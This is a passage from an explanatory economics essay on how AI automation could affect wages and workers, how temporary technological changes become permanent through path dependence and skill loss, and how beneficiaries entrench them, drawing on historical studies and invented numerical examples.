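| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The more exposed zones lost about one manufacturing job in seven, yet by 2019 they had gained more jobs overall than the less exposed ones. Because their populations had also grown, their employment rate was still about one percentage point lower, although that estimate is imprecise. Most of the new jobs went to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American jobs. Many of these jobs were in relatively low-paying industries, such as retail, restaurants and schools.

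By 2019, people who had worked in manufacturing in exposed zones in 2000 were nearly as likely to have a job as those in less exposed zones. But they were less likely to have moved to a job elsewhere, and more likely to have left manufacturing for other local work. Those who had started on low or middling pay were also less likely to have risen into the best-paid third of workers. The number of jobs alone would have made the exposed zones appear to be thriving in 2019.

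All of these estimates compare zones with one another, so they would miss any effect of Chinese imports that raised or lowered employment equally everywhere. Autor and colleagues report that job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, whose firms sold much more to China as its economy grew.

Their explanation of why exposed places gained jobs is tentative. Factory workers stayed in their towns as they aged, and their federal pensions and health insurance brought in money. That money paid for nurses and care workers, whose children needed teachers. If this is right, the rest of the country helped pay for the recovery. An AI shock that hit most places at once would leave fewer prosperous places to help.

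### People who start work later

The telephone study is more encouraging about later cohorts. After a city switched to dial, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women with jobs. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often found office work at similar pay, whereas teenagers were more likely to wait tables for lower pay. Young women's wages showed no sign of falling overall, although the data are too noisy to rule out a fall of 10 per cent.

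Later cohorts don't always do so well. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after telephone exchanges switched to dial. In areas exposed to Chinese competition, people without degrees held fewer well-paid jobs in 2019 than they otherwise would have, while graduates held more.

Workers' recovery during Britain's industrial revolution may be the slowest on record. *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes estimates by the economic historian Robert Allen that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1844. Allen found that the rate of profit doubled while wages stagnated, and that wages began to keep pace with output only after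 the middle of the century, by which time someone who started work in 1800 could have reached the end of their working life.

It is less clear whether machines were to blame. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that labour's share of national income had changed little. He distinguishes wages measured in what workers buy from wages measured in what they produce. If bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth, a weaver's pay can keep up with the value of his cloth and still buy hardly any more bread. Crafts concludes that Britain's Industrial Revolution was not a case in which labour-saving technology seriously reduced labour's share. If he is right, Britain is still evidence that economic growth can take two generations to reach ordinary wages, but it is poor evidence about the effects of automation.

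### What AI has done to workers so far

Nobody can yet know how workers who lose their jobs to AI will be doing ten years later, but economists can estimate who would struggle most. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of workers' capacity to cope with losing a job, covering occupations that employ about 92 per cent of the American workforce. Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 23.9 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent of the workforce, combined high exposure with low capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

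These figures measure exposure, not predicted layoffs. About 7.5 million exposed workers fall in between, neither above the median nor in the most vulnerable group. The main weakness of such an index is that it works best when one occupation shrinks and the rest of the economy changes little. An accountant with savings and transferable skills is well placed if only accountants lose work, but worse placed if analysts, lawyers and programmers are applying for the same jobs.

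The clearest sign of an effect is among people at the start of their careers. In an August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. This looks like the reverse of the telephone case, where automation did most harm to women already in the job, because the two studies measure different things. Feigenbaum and Gross counted jobs of every kind and found that later cohorts of young women recovered. If they had counted only switchboard jobs, they too would have found a collapse. Similarly, the gap in exposed occupations need not cause a spike in graduate unemployment, since graduates who can't become programmers may be finding other work.

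Remote work, rather than AI, could explain the gap. Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and a firm whose experienced staff are at home may be reluctant to hire beginners who need to learn from someone beside them. AI and remote work could also reinforce each other's effects. The evidence so far suggests that some young workers in some occupations face a real problem, but not that the labour market is generally failing to absorb young workers.

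### Why earlier workers found other work

Feigenbaum and Gross tried to explain why young women's employment held up. Dial telephones did not make other businesses productive enough to hire more people, since they saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, and the price of service usually went up. They also found no sign that young white women pushed other groups out of office jobs. The explanation that fits best is a theory by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in which automation makes some workers easier to hire and firms respond by finding new uses for them.

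Secretaries are the best example. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs after the switch to dial was in local industries that had never employed secretaries. Doctors, for instance, began hiring medical stenographers to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some of these employers may have wanted such help for years but couldn't compete with the telephone company for staff. The same pattern did not appear for waitresses, and the evidence is indirect because the census recorded occupations and industries but not tasks. It is still better evidence than the general observation that past technologies created jobs, because it comes from comparing cities that had lost their telephone operator jobs with cities that hadn't yet.

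Recovery therefore depended on the appearance of new tasks that people could do and that employers would pay them to do. A mechanical switch could connect calls, but it couldn't take dictation, so a doctor who wanted a record of his consultations had to hire someone. Today an AI system can produce that record. If AI could do each new task about as soon as anyone thought of it, and more cheaply than a person, little of the new work would go to people, even if there was a great deal of it.

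### Wages when AI can do the new tasks too

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would happen to wages as this condition weakened. In the model, production requires many tasks of differing complexity, and advancing technology makes it possible to automate increasingly complex ones. The tasks complement each other, so doing twice as much of one is of little use without more of the rest. Automation pushes wages up because machines do more of the automated tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes wages down because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks.

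A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. A machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do. For one plausible degree of complementarity, output and the wage are

```
output = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]
wage   = [output × (1 − Φ) / L]²
```

These formulas hold until Φ reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point there are too many people for the tasks only people can do, so some of them work alongside machines and everyone earns what a machine produces, which is 1. With 100 workers, the wage is as follows.

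| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 400 machines | Wage with 1,600 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first in both columns, because people do the tasks machines can't and have more to work with. Once 80 per cent of tasks are automated, wages are back at their starting point with 400 machines but still high with 1,600. This is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But no number of machines keeps wages high once machines can do every task. At that point, the economy with 1,600 machines produces 17 times as much as it did with none, and workers receive about 6 per cent of the output.

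Korinek and Suh find that long-run wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is no limit, and enough very complex tasks remain, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. In the invented example, they fall only to where they began, because workers could always produce on their own, as before. Wages could fall further if production needs something scarce that nobody can make more of, such as land. Machine owners would bid up its price, and people might no longer be able to afford what they need to work on their own.

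Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result in the conference volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce. In his model, human wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

If wages fell in this way, workers, their towns and later cohorts would all fail to recover. Retraining would not help, since no other occupation would pay what their old ones did. Even in a much richer society, people who live by their wages would suffer a lasting loss unless they also owned some of the machines or had the political power to claim part of the income the machines produced.

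### What might keep wages up

One reply is that people will always want some things from other people. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and few people would pay to watch machines play tennis. In the model, Φ would then never reach 100 per cent. If a tenth of the tasks in the invented economy always needed a person, wages would keep rising towards 100 times their starting level as the machines multiplied.

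That result holds only if the rest of the economy cannot grow without the human tasks. Restrepo calls such work "essential" and all other work "accessory". If people keep only accessory work, labour's share of income can approach zero even though people still have jobs. Tennis matches and handmade furniture look accessory, since steel production, for example, doesn't depend on them. A legal rule that a person must approve every medical treatment would make human work essential, but only while the rule lasted. The preference for human work is therefore a good reason to expect some jobs to survive, but a weaker reason to expect enough well-paid jobs for everyone who wants one.

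Similarly, bottlenecks raise wages only if workers are in short supply. The bottlenecks Ben Jones describes would slow innovation, which doesn't by itself raise pay. If drug development has to wait for a three-year trial, the trial creates some work for nurses and technicians, but much of the three years is spent waiting for results.

Adoption may also be slow. In a model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, firms at first make poor use of abundant machine intelligence because managers are slow to redesign work around it. More occupations could then shrink through retirement alone, and students could choose other careers. This would greatly reduce the harm to people already in work, who suffered most in the telephone case. But the firms in the model do eventually reorganise, so slow adoption only delays the question of what later cohorts will do.

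### Evidence that could settle the question

Economists could repeat the telephone study with AI, comparing firms and regions that adopt it early with similar ones that adopt it later. If the condition for recovery still holds, young people in the early places should find other kinds of work within about ten years, some of it in industries that hadn't employed such workers before. If the condition is failing, new kinds of job may still appear, but firms will take less and less time to automate them. Comparing exposed jobs that people can do from home with those they can't would help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

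Wages need a different test, because most of the best studies compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, and that comparison could be badly misleading if AI could do most work. Suppose laid-off programmers train as electricians and push electricians' pay down. The pay gap between the two occupations narrows, which looks like recovery, but both groups are worse off than before. The level of real pay would be more informative, especially in occupations that AI can't yet do. If the bottleneck argument is right, pay in those occupations should keep rising even as more people enter them. If people's preference for human work is enough to support wages, the price of human teaching or care should rise relative to the price of the AI version, and customers should keep paying it.

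In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so a few years of rising pay would not show that wages are safe. With 400 machines in the example, wages more than double before falling. A better warning sign would be people moving into a shrinking set of tasks while AI keeps taking over the newest ones, even if everyone's pay is still rising.

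## Path dependence: how a temporary change can become permanent

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages stay low for as long as machines can do the work. Other effects can outlast their causes. Suppose a tax office adopts an AI system because it can't find enough clerks, and three years later clerks are plentiful again. The office may keep the AI even though it would hire people if it were starting afresh. People who profit from the system may protect it. Even if nobody does, the office may keep it because going back would cost too much, or because the AI has become more useful as other offices have adopted it.

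### How an early lead becomes permanent

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Engineers learn from each user's problems, and some technologies are worth more when others use them too. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge if connecting lines use the same one.

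Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out what increasing returns do to a contest between two new technologies, A and B. He published the model in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B. Each user chooses whichever technology is worth more to her at that moment, and keeps it. For someone who naturally prefers B, the values are

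```
value of A = a + s × (number already using A)
value of B = b + s × (number already using B)
```

Here *b* is larger than *a*, and *s* is the value each earlier adopter adds to a technology. She therefore chooses A once its lead in users exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. If she prefers B by 10 units and each adopter adds 0.5, A needs a lead of more than 20. For example, if *a* is 0 and 61 people use A while 40 use B, A is worth 30.5 to her and B is worth 10 + 20 = 30.

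From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. At 61 users to 40, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 units would have persuaded her to choose B. After another 100 people have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 50 units. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't revive a technology that has fallen this far behind, and that a large enough one may drive out the leader rather than balance the two.

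Chance can decide which technology wins. If A's supporters also prefer it by 10 units, the contest is like a coin-tossing game that ends when one side is 21 ahead, which takes 441 adopters on average. If A's supporters prefer it by 20 units and B's supporters prefer B by 10, users as a whole would be better off with A, but B would still win about one time in three.

Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and it remains after those conditions have changed. Suppose tax offices that are giving up paper files can choose between full automation and software that helps clerks. During a shortage of clerks, the first 21 offices choose full automation. After the shortage ends, keeping clerks would be worth 10 units more than automation to each later office if no other office had automated. But the first 21 adoptions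 have added 10.5 units to the value of automation, so the later offices automate too, and the temporary shortage permanently changes how the country assesses its taxes.

The QWERTY keyboard is Arthur's best-known example. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that the typing bars of his machine would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the arrangement and teachers taught it, so it survived long after typewriters had stopped jamming. The direction of clock hands is a purer case, because neither direction is better. The clock that Uccello painted for Florence cathedral in 1443 runs anticlockwise, but clockmakers gave up that convention after about 1550.

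These results depend on returns that keep increasing. If the benefits of learning run out, two technologies can share the market. If a technology becomes more expensive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have used the best sites for dams, later users turn to the alternative and early accidents average out. The same could happen with AI if more users meant a higher price for computing power. The users in Arthur's model also choose without thinking about what later users will do. Users who did think ahead could still be locked in, because if everyone expects A to win, choosing A is sensible and the expectation comes true.

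### Why going back needs a bigger reason than staying put

An organisation can also get stuck without anyone else's influence. Suppose that an agency can borrow at 5 per cent interest, that automating its work costs 100 million, and that restoring the old system later would cost 150 million. For simplicity, suppose it also expects this year's gain or loss to continue forever. Borrowing 100 million costs 5 million a year, so the agency automates only if it would gain more than that. Borrowing 150 million costs 7.5 million a year, so it restores the old system only if it is losing more than that by using AI.

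| Yearly gain from AI compared with clerks | An agency that has clerks | An agency that has AI |
|---|---|---|
| +8 million | automates | keeps the AI |
| +3 million | keeps its clerks | keeps the AI |
| −4 million | keeps its clerks | keeps the AI |
| −8 million | keeps its clerks | restores its clerks |

In the two middle rows, the better choice depends on whether the agency has already automated. Suppose AI saves 8 million a year, so the agency automates, and then the supplier raises its price until the AI costs 4 million a year more than clerks would. A neighbouring agency that never automated is better off with its clerks. The first agency still rightly keeps its AI, because going back would cost 7.5 million a year in interest to save 4 million. The change outlasts the original reason for it, which is called hysteresis. This requires only a cost that the agency can't recover by reversing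 its decision.

The economist Avinash Dixit showed in the late 1980s that uncertainty makes hysteresis stronger. Suppose the AI will lose the agency 8 million this year, and that from next year the loss will be either 16 million a year or nothing, with equal probability. The expected loss is still 8 million a year, so restoring the clerks now would save 160 million in present value and cost 150 million, a gain of 10 million. But waiting a year and restoring them only if the loss turns out to be 16 million is worth about 81 million. The agency therefore waits, even though the AI is losing more than 7.5 million a year. If each year brings a new reason to wait, the agency may keep the AI for a long time.

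Hysteresis of this kind weakens as equipment wears out. If the AI system needed replacing, the agency would have to spend 100 million just to keep its current arrangement. Going back would cost only 50 million more than replacing it, and a loss of more than 2.5 million a year would justify that. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore review a system when it is due for replacement, because leaving is cheapest then.

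### Bombed cities, river towns and an airport

Cities are a good test of these ideas because they also have increasing returns. Firms want to be near workers and customers, who in turn want to be near firms. If history alone decides where cities grow, a large enough shock should be able to move them permanently.

During the Second World War, Allied bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared the growth of about 300 cities, most of which the bombing had barely touched. The typical bombed city returned to its former relative size within about 15 years. The bombers may have hit cities that were already growing quickly, which would exaggerate the recovery, but after adjusting for earlier growth, the paper still found that the cities had made up about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and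 all of it by 1965. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier trend. Government aid added less than one percentage point to the growth of the worst-hit cities between 1947 and 1960. A follow-up, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), found that bombed cities typically recovered even the specific industries they had before.

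They attribute this to a city's natural advantages, which survived the bombing. Unlike the erosion of the Dust Bowl, bombing left the land as useful as before, so people came back to the same harbours and plains.

American river towns kept their populations after losing their natural advantages. Before the railways, boats carrying goods down a river had to stop at the first waterfall, where traders unloaded the cargo and carried it overland. Towns grew up at these portages. Richmond stands at the falls of the James River, where tobacco growers from the interior met ocean-going ships. Canals and railways made the stop unnecessary in the nineteenth century. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, report that the average county at such a site had 13.1 per cent of its river's water-transport jobs in 1880, but only 2.6 per cent in 1930. Yet the towns did not shrink relative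 to other places that had once been equally dense.

Bleakley and Lin's preferred explanation is coordination. People want to live near other people, and many sites would have served equally well. The waterfalls determined which sites they chose, and nobody has since had a reason to move to an empty site alone. Leftover buildings don't seem to be the reason, because only a small fraction of today's housing dates from the time when portages mattered, and that fraction is even smaller in portage towns than elsewhere in the study. Bleakley and Lin could not rule out some other large asset they hadn't measured.

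Berlin was Germany's main air hub before the Second World War, but the country's division left West Berlin surrounded by the communist East, and the hub moved to Frankfurt. Reunification in 1990 removed the reason for the move, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011), in *History and Industry Location*, concluded that it had shifted from one stable state to another. An earlier version of the study reported no sign of the hub returning to Berlin, and evidence that changes in economic fundamentals did not explain the move.

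Cities stayed where they were in both Japan and the United States, even though the two results look like opposites. The bombs removed people and buildings but gave no one a reason to gather elsewhere. The railways removed the towns' original purpose but left the people, whose presence was reason enough for others to stay. On this reading, a city recovers if people expect one another to come back. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, found support for this in Hiroshima, whose centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years of the bomb. The natural features they could observe did not explain the recovery, but the pull of other people and firms did. Their model also has an outcome in which the centre never recovers, and expectations may have determined which outcome occurred.

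Berlin's airport probably failed to recover because the shock lasted so long. The heaviest bombing of Japan came in the last five months of the war, which was too short a time for a rival city to replace Hiroshima. Germany was divided for four decades, during which airlines built up their connections at Frankfurt and came to expect other airlines to be there. Geography may matter as well. Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural advantages vary more in Japan than in the flat American South and Midwest, so they would have drawn people back to the old sites more strongly. With so few cases, we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

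All these studies measure where activity takes place, which can hide what happened to the people. Tokyo recovered as a city, but Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes modest inequalities there that were linked to the firebombing and persisted for decades.

If AI works the same way, the length of an experiment should matter more than its size. If a ministry gave all of its schools' marking to AI for six months and then reversed the decision, teachers would go back to marking, much as the residents of Hiroshima went back to the city centre. After twenty years of AI marking, universities would have stopped teaching people to mark, publishers would have designed their examinations for machines, and any school that wanted to go back would have to do so alone.

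### Whether someone would profit from going back

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this kind of argument, thought people rarely stay stuck with a worse technology when they know of a better one and could profitably switch. If the better technology would more than repay the cost of changing, somebody can make money by arranging the change. For example, its owner could offer it cheaply to early users and charge later ones more. They did accept that history matters and that people sometimes regret their choices in hindsight.

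Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had cited a report that the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932, was 35 per cent faster than QWERTY. They judged the evidence for its superiority weak, and pointed out that its inventor was involved in some of the tests. If the gain had been that large, an employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the benefit, whatever keyboard other employers used.

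Paul David, whose 1985 article made the keyboard famous among economists, replied that path dependence concerns how an outcome comes about, and that the outcome need not be inefficient. His reply is persuasive when the question is whether a change is permanent. The agency that loses 4 million a year on its AI is making no mistake, and no one would profit from reversing the change, but the change is still permanent. If the objection is right, people will rarely pass up a worthwhile chance to reverse a change, but it doesn't follow that they will usually have one.

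The objection is also weaker when nobody owns the better alternative. By design, Arthur's model excludes technologies whose owners can set prices, and Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy would work best for those technologies. An AI company with a better product can afford to lose money on its first customers, so governments and firms should find it fairly easy to switch from a bad AI system to a good one. But nobody owns the practice of assessing tax returns by hand, so no company could subsidise the first few offices to bring back their clerks and then recover the money from the rest. If full automation turned out to be the worse choice for a country as a whole, its government would have to organise the switch back to clerks itself.

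### Skills that fade and skills that nobody learns

People who let AI do a task may forget how to do it themselves, which is an obstacle to going back that a waterfall or a keyboard doesn't create. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

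That is a fall of about a fifth within a few months, among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the result is uncertain, with plausible values ranging from a fall of less than 2 percentage points to one of more than 10. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. It involved only 19 doctors, and it can't show whether they would have regained their skill after a few weeks of working without AI, which matters most for reversal.

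Practice can probably restore much of the skill an experienced doctor has lost, but it can't restore what a younger doctor never learned. If careers last 40 years and newcomers learn only to work with AI, half of the people who knew the manual method will have retired after 20 years, and all of them after 40. Their number falls slowly and predictably during that time, without causing any visible problems.

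The number of people who keep the skill makes a surprising difference to how quickly an organisation could recover it. Suppose an office would need 1,000 clerks to do its work by hand, and each clerk can train two recruits a year, who can then train others.

- If it has kept 100 clerks, it will have 900 after two years and more than enough during the third.
- If it has kept 10, it will have 810 after four years and enough during the fifth.
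- If it has kept none and can't hire any from elsewhere, it has nobody to teach the first recruit.

So cutting the reserve from 100 clerks to 10 adds about two years to rebuilding, but if the office loses the last ten as well, it could lose the skill altogether. In practice, it might relearn the skill by borrowing teachers from a country that had automated later, or by working the method out again from old manuals. If every country automated at about the same time, there would be no teachers to borrow. A small reserve is much more useful for rebuilding than for emergencies. If the AI failed tomorrow, 100 clerks could do only a tenth of the work, and the rest would pile up.

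Skills are also of little use without the procedures that went with them. Suppose the office has stopped printing forms, closed the rooms where clerks met taxpayers, and let its software store records in a format that people can't read. A retired clerk who remembers the whole tax code still couldn't assess a return there. Each of these changes saves money, and the office may not consider how much harder they make it to return to the old system. In the earlier example, if dismantled procedures and lost skills raised the cost of restoring the old system from 150 million to 300 million, the AI would have to lose 15 million a year before switching back was worthwhile.

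### When nobody checks the machine

People may also keep their jobs but stop checking what AI produces. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. For example, using invented payoffs, suppose two accounting firms each earn 3 if both check the AI's work. If only one stops checking, it works faster and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If neither checks, clients trust both less and each earns 2. Each firm earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop.

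A prisoner's dilemma on its own doesn't involve path dependence, although Hila calls the outcome of this one "delegation lock-in". The outcome is the same whatever happened before, and a change in the payoffs can reverse it at once. If a regulator fined each firm 2 for failing to check, each would do better by checking whatever the other did, and both would start checking again. The outcome becomes hard to reverse only if the firms have forgotten how to check.

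This possibility enters through a change that Hila makes to Arthur's formula:

```
value of delegating = quality(n)/effort + r × n
```

Here *n* is the number of people who delegate without checking, and *r* is the benefit each of them gets from doing what others do. Beyond some level of use, quality falls as *n* rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. Suppose effort is 1, *r* is 0.06, and quality falls from 10 to 5 as *n* rises from 100 to 200. The value of delegating then rises from 16 to 17, so people have slightly more reason to delegate even though quality has halved. By that point people might no longer be able to recognise an error, and a fine might only make them pretend to check.

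Hila offers no data on how often people check AI's work, and assumes that quality falls beyond some level without estimating that level. The paper also describes two better outcomes. In one, a minority of people keep checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand the answer, which prevents everyone else from giving up. In the other, institutions require audits and records of where each claim came from. Either would help catch errors and preserve the ability to check.

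Mistakes can also provoke opposition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises recent scenarios of gradual decline under AI for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for leaving out the conflict and organised opposition that new technologies have often met. The same criticism applies to Arthur's model, in which nobody objects beyond the threshold. But opposition may come too late to reverse the change. If a tax office were caught sending out wrong bills after most of its former clerks had retired, it would be more likely to buy a different AI system than to go back to assessing returns by hand.

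## Entrenchment: how those who gain from a change keep it in place

Opposition can also fail because somebody pays to defeat it. Suppose the tax office's AI costs 80 million a year more than clerks would, and 50 million of that is profit for the supplier. With 10 million taxpayers, each loses 8 a year. Few people would give up an afternoon to save 8, but the supplier would spend up to 50 million a year to keep the contract. It can hire former ministers and warn every legislator that a change would delay refunds in her district.

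An entrenched change lasts because the people who gain from it keep spending money, effort or force to defend it, whereas path dependence would keep a change in place even if nobody defended it. One test is to ask what would happen if the defenders stopped. Suppose an office has replaced its clerks with AI, and the AI's supplier lobbies to keep it there. If the office would go back to clerks once the lobbying ended, the change was entrenched. If no clerks were left to hire, the AI would stay anyway because of path dependence. The two can also work together, for example if the supplier pays for the last clerks to retire early so that it won't have to lobby later. Entrenchment can end when its defenders run out of money, allies or unity.

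### Why politics is prone to entrenchment

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that early winners are even harder to dislodge in politics than in markets. A voter can't change the government alone, the way a customer can change telephone companies, so people hesitate to back a cause until others do. Laws bind even those who dislike them. Officeholders can use their power to gain more, by redrawing electoral districts or cutting off a rival's funds. It is also hard to tell what a policy has done, so mistaken beliefs about it can survive for decades.

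Markets have some protection against lasting mistakes, because a rival firm can profit by correcting them. Pierson thought this protection was weaker in politics, where few people plan beyond the next election and those who write the rules often deliberately make them hard to change. Chile's 1980 constitution, written under the dictator Augusto Pinochet, is an example. Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990, but his constitution reserved nine Senate seats for appointees and let him command the army until 1998. Chile did not abolish the appointed seats until 2005.

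Pierson's argument explains why power tends to last, but ruling groups have sometimes given it away. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have modelled why elites share formal power and how they can keep their privileges after losing it.

### Why elites extend the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich in several European countries gave the vote to people who could then tax them. They could have kept power and handed over some money instead, but Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying.

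In their model, citizens can threaten a revolution only now and then, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. The elite is willing to redistribute income at such a moment, but has no reason to continue once the threat has passed. The citizens know this, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes even when they can't threaten a revolution.

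Some invented numbers show when the elite has to give way. Suppose redistribution is worth 10 billion a year to the citizens, and a sum next year is worth 10 per cent less to them than the same sum now. Democracy, which would bring them 10 billion every year, is then worth 100 billion in total. A revolution would be worth 60 billion after allowing for the damage it does. If the elite stays in power and pays only when it feels threatened, the citizens can expect

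```
value of the elite's payments = 10 + 90q
```

where *q* is the chance of a threat in any later year. If threats come one year in five, the payments are worth 28 billion, so the citizens would revolt and the elite must extend the vote to stop them. If threats come seven years in ten, the payments are worth 73 billion, and the elite can keep its power. So citizens who are rarely able to revolt may get the vote, while citizens who can nearly always revolt may get only money. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement, got social insurance long before it got full parliamentary democracy.

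Some direct evidence suggests that unrest mattered. Between the British elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in the Swing riots burned ricks and smashed threshing machines. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that constituencies close to the riots then elected more supporters of parliamentary reform, which passed in 1832. But Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a wider franchise anyway, because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours and more on public services such as clean water. These explanations could both be true of Britain, since some people may have backed reform because they feared unrest and others because they wanted better services.

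The model also assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. When Acemoglu and Robinson allowed for coups in a 2001 paper, very unequal societies could swing between democracy and dictatorship, because the rich had so much to gain from ending redistribution. In both versions the outcome depends on the citizens' ability to threaten the elite, which would shrink if, for example, AI let a government put down a revolt with few soldiers.

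### How elites can lose the vote and keep the economy

Giving citizens the vote may change less than it seems to, even if nobody takes it back. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) considers landowners who have lost formal power but can still invest in actual power by bribing politicians, funding parties or hiring armed men. The side with more total power decides how the economy works, for instance whether labourers may leave for a better-paid job. Landowners invest more readily than citizens because there are fewer of them and each has more to gain.

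Suppose control of the economy is worth 60 million a year to the landowners, and having the vote offsets the harm to citizens from 10 million of the landowners' spending. Amounts in the table are in millions.

| Landowners spend | Chance of control if citizens can't vote | Expected gain after spending | Chance of control if citizens can vote | Expected gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
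| 10 | 40% | 14 | 0% | −10 |
| 20 | 60% | 16 | 40% | 4 |
| 30 | 70% | 12 | 60% | 6 |
| 40 | 75% | 5 | 70% | 2 |

Before the citizens can vote, the landowners do best by spending 20 million, which gives them a 60 per cent chance of control. Once the citizens can vote, the landowners do best by spending 30 million, which leaves them poorer but with the same chance of control.

In the model's basic version, elites always exactly offset their loss of formal power, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that elites "partially or even fully offset" this loss. If democracy limits what elites can do with their money, or if economic institutions are costly to change, a country that is democratic today is more likely to be democratic tomorrow. If political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, the result can be what Acemoglu and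 Robinson call a captured democracy, which survives but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite.

The example also shows when landowners give up. If the vote were worth 20 million of spending to the citizens instead of 10 million, the landowners would need to spend 40 million for a 60 per cent chance of winning 60 million, and would lose 4 million on average. No other amount would be profitable either, so they would spend nothing. A reform that shifts power slightly may therefore provoke just enough resistance to cancel it, while a larger one ends the resistance.

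### The American South after slavery

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the model with the American South. The Civil War ended slavery in 1865, and within five years Black men had the right to vote. White planters had lost their largest asset and much of their formal power, but most still owned their land. Southern states passed vagrancy laws that punished Black workers for being unemployed, and barred employers from hiring away each other's labourers. Many freed families became sharecroppers, paying rent with part of their crop and often staying in debt to the landowner. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups attacked and killed Black voters and officials.

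From 1890, southern states also took back formal power, using poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Most Black southerners could not vote freely again until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

By then, machines had begun to pick cotton and millions of Black southerners had moved north. In the invented example, if control were worth only 40 million to the landowners, no amount of spending would be worthwhile once citizens had the vote. A fall in the value of cheap farm labour may have weakened the planters' resistance in the same way. But the civil rights movement and the federal government's willingness to enforce the law, which came at about the same time, are at least as good an explanation.

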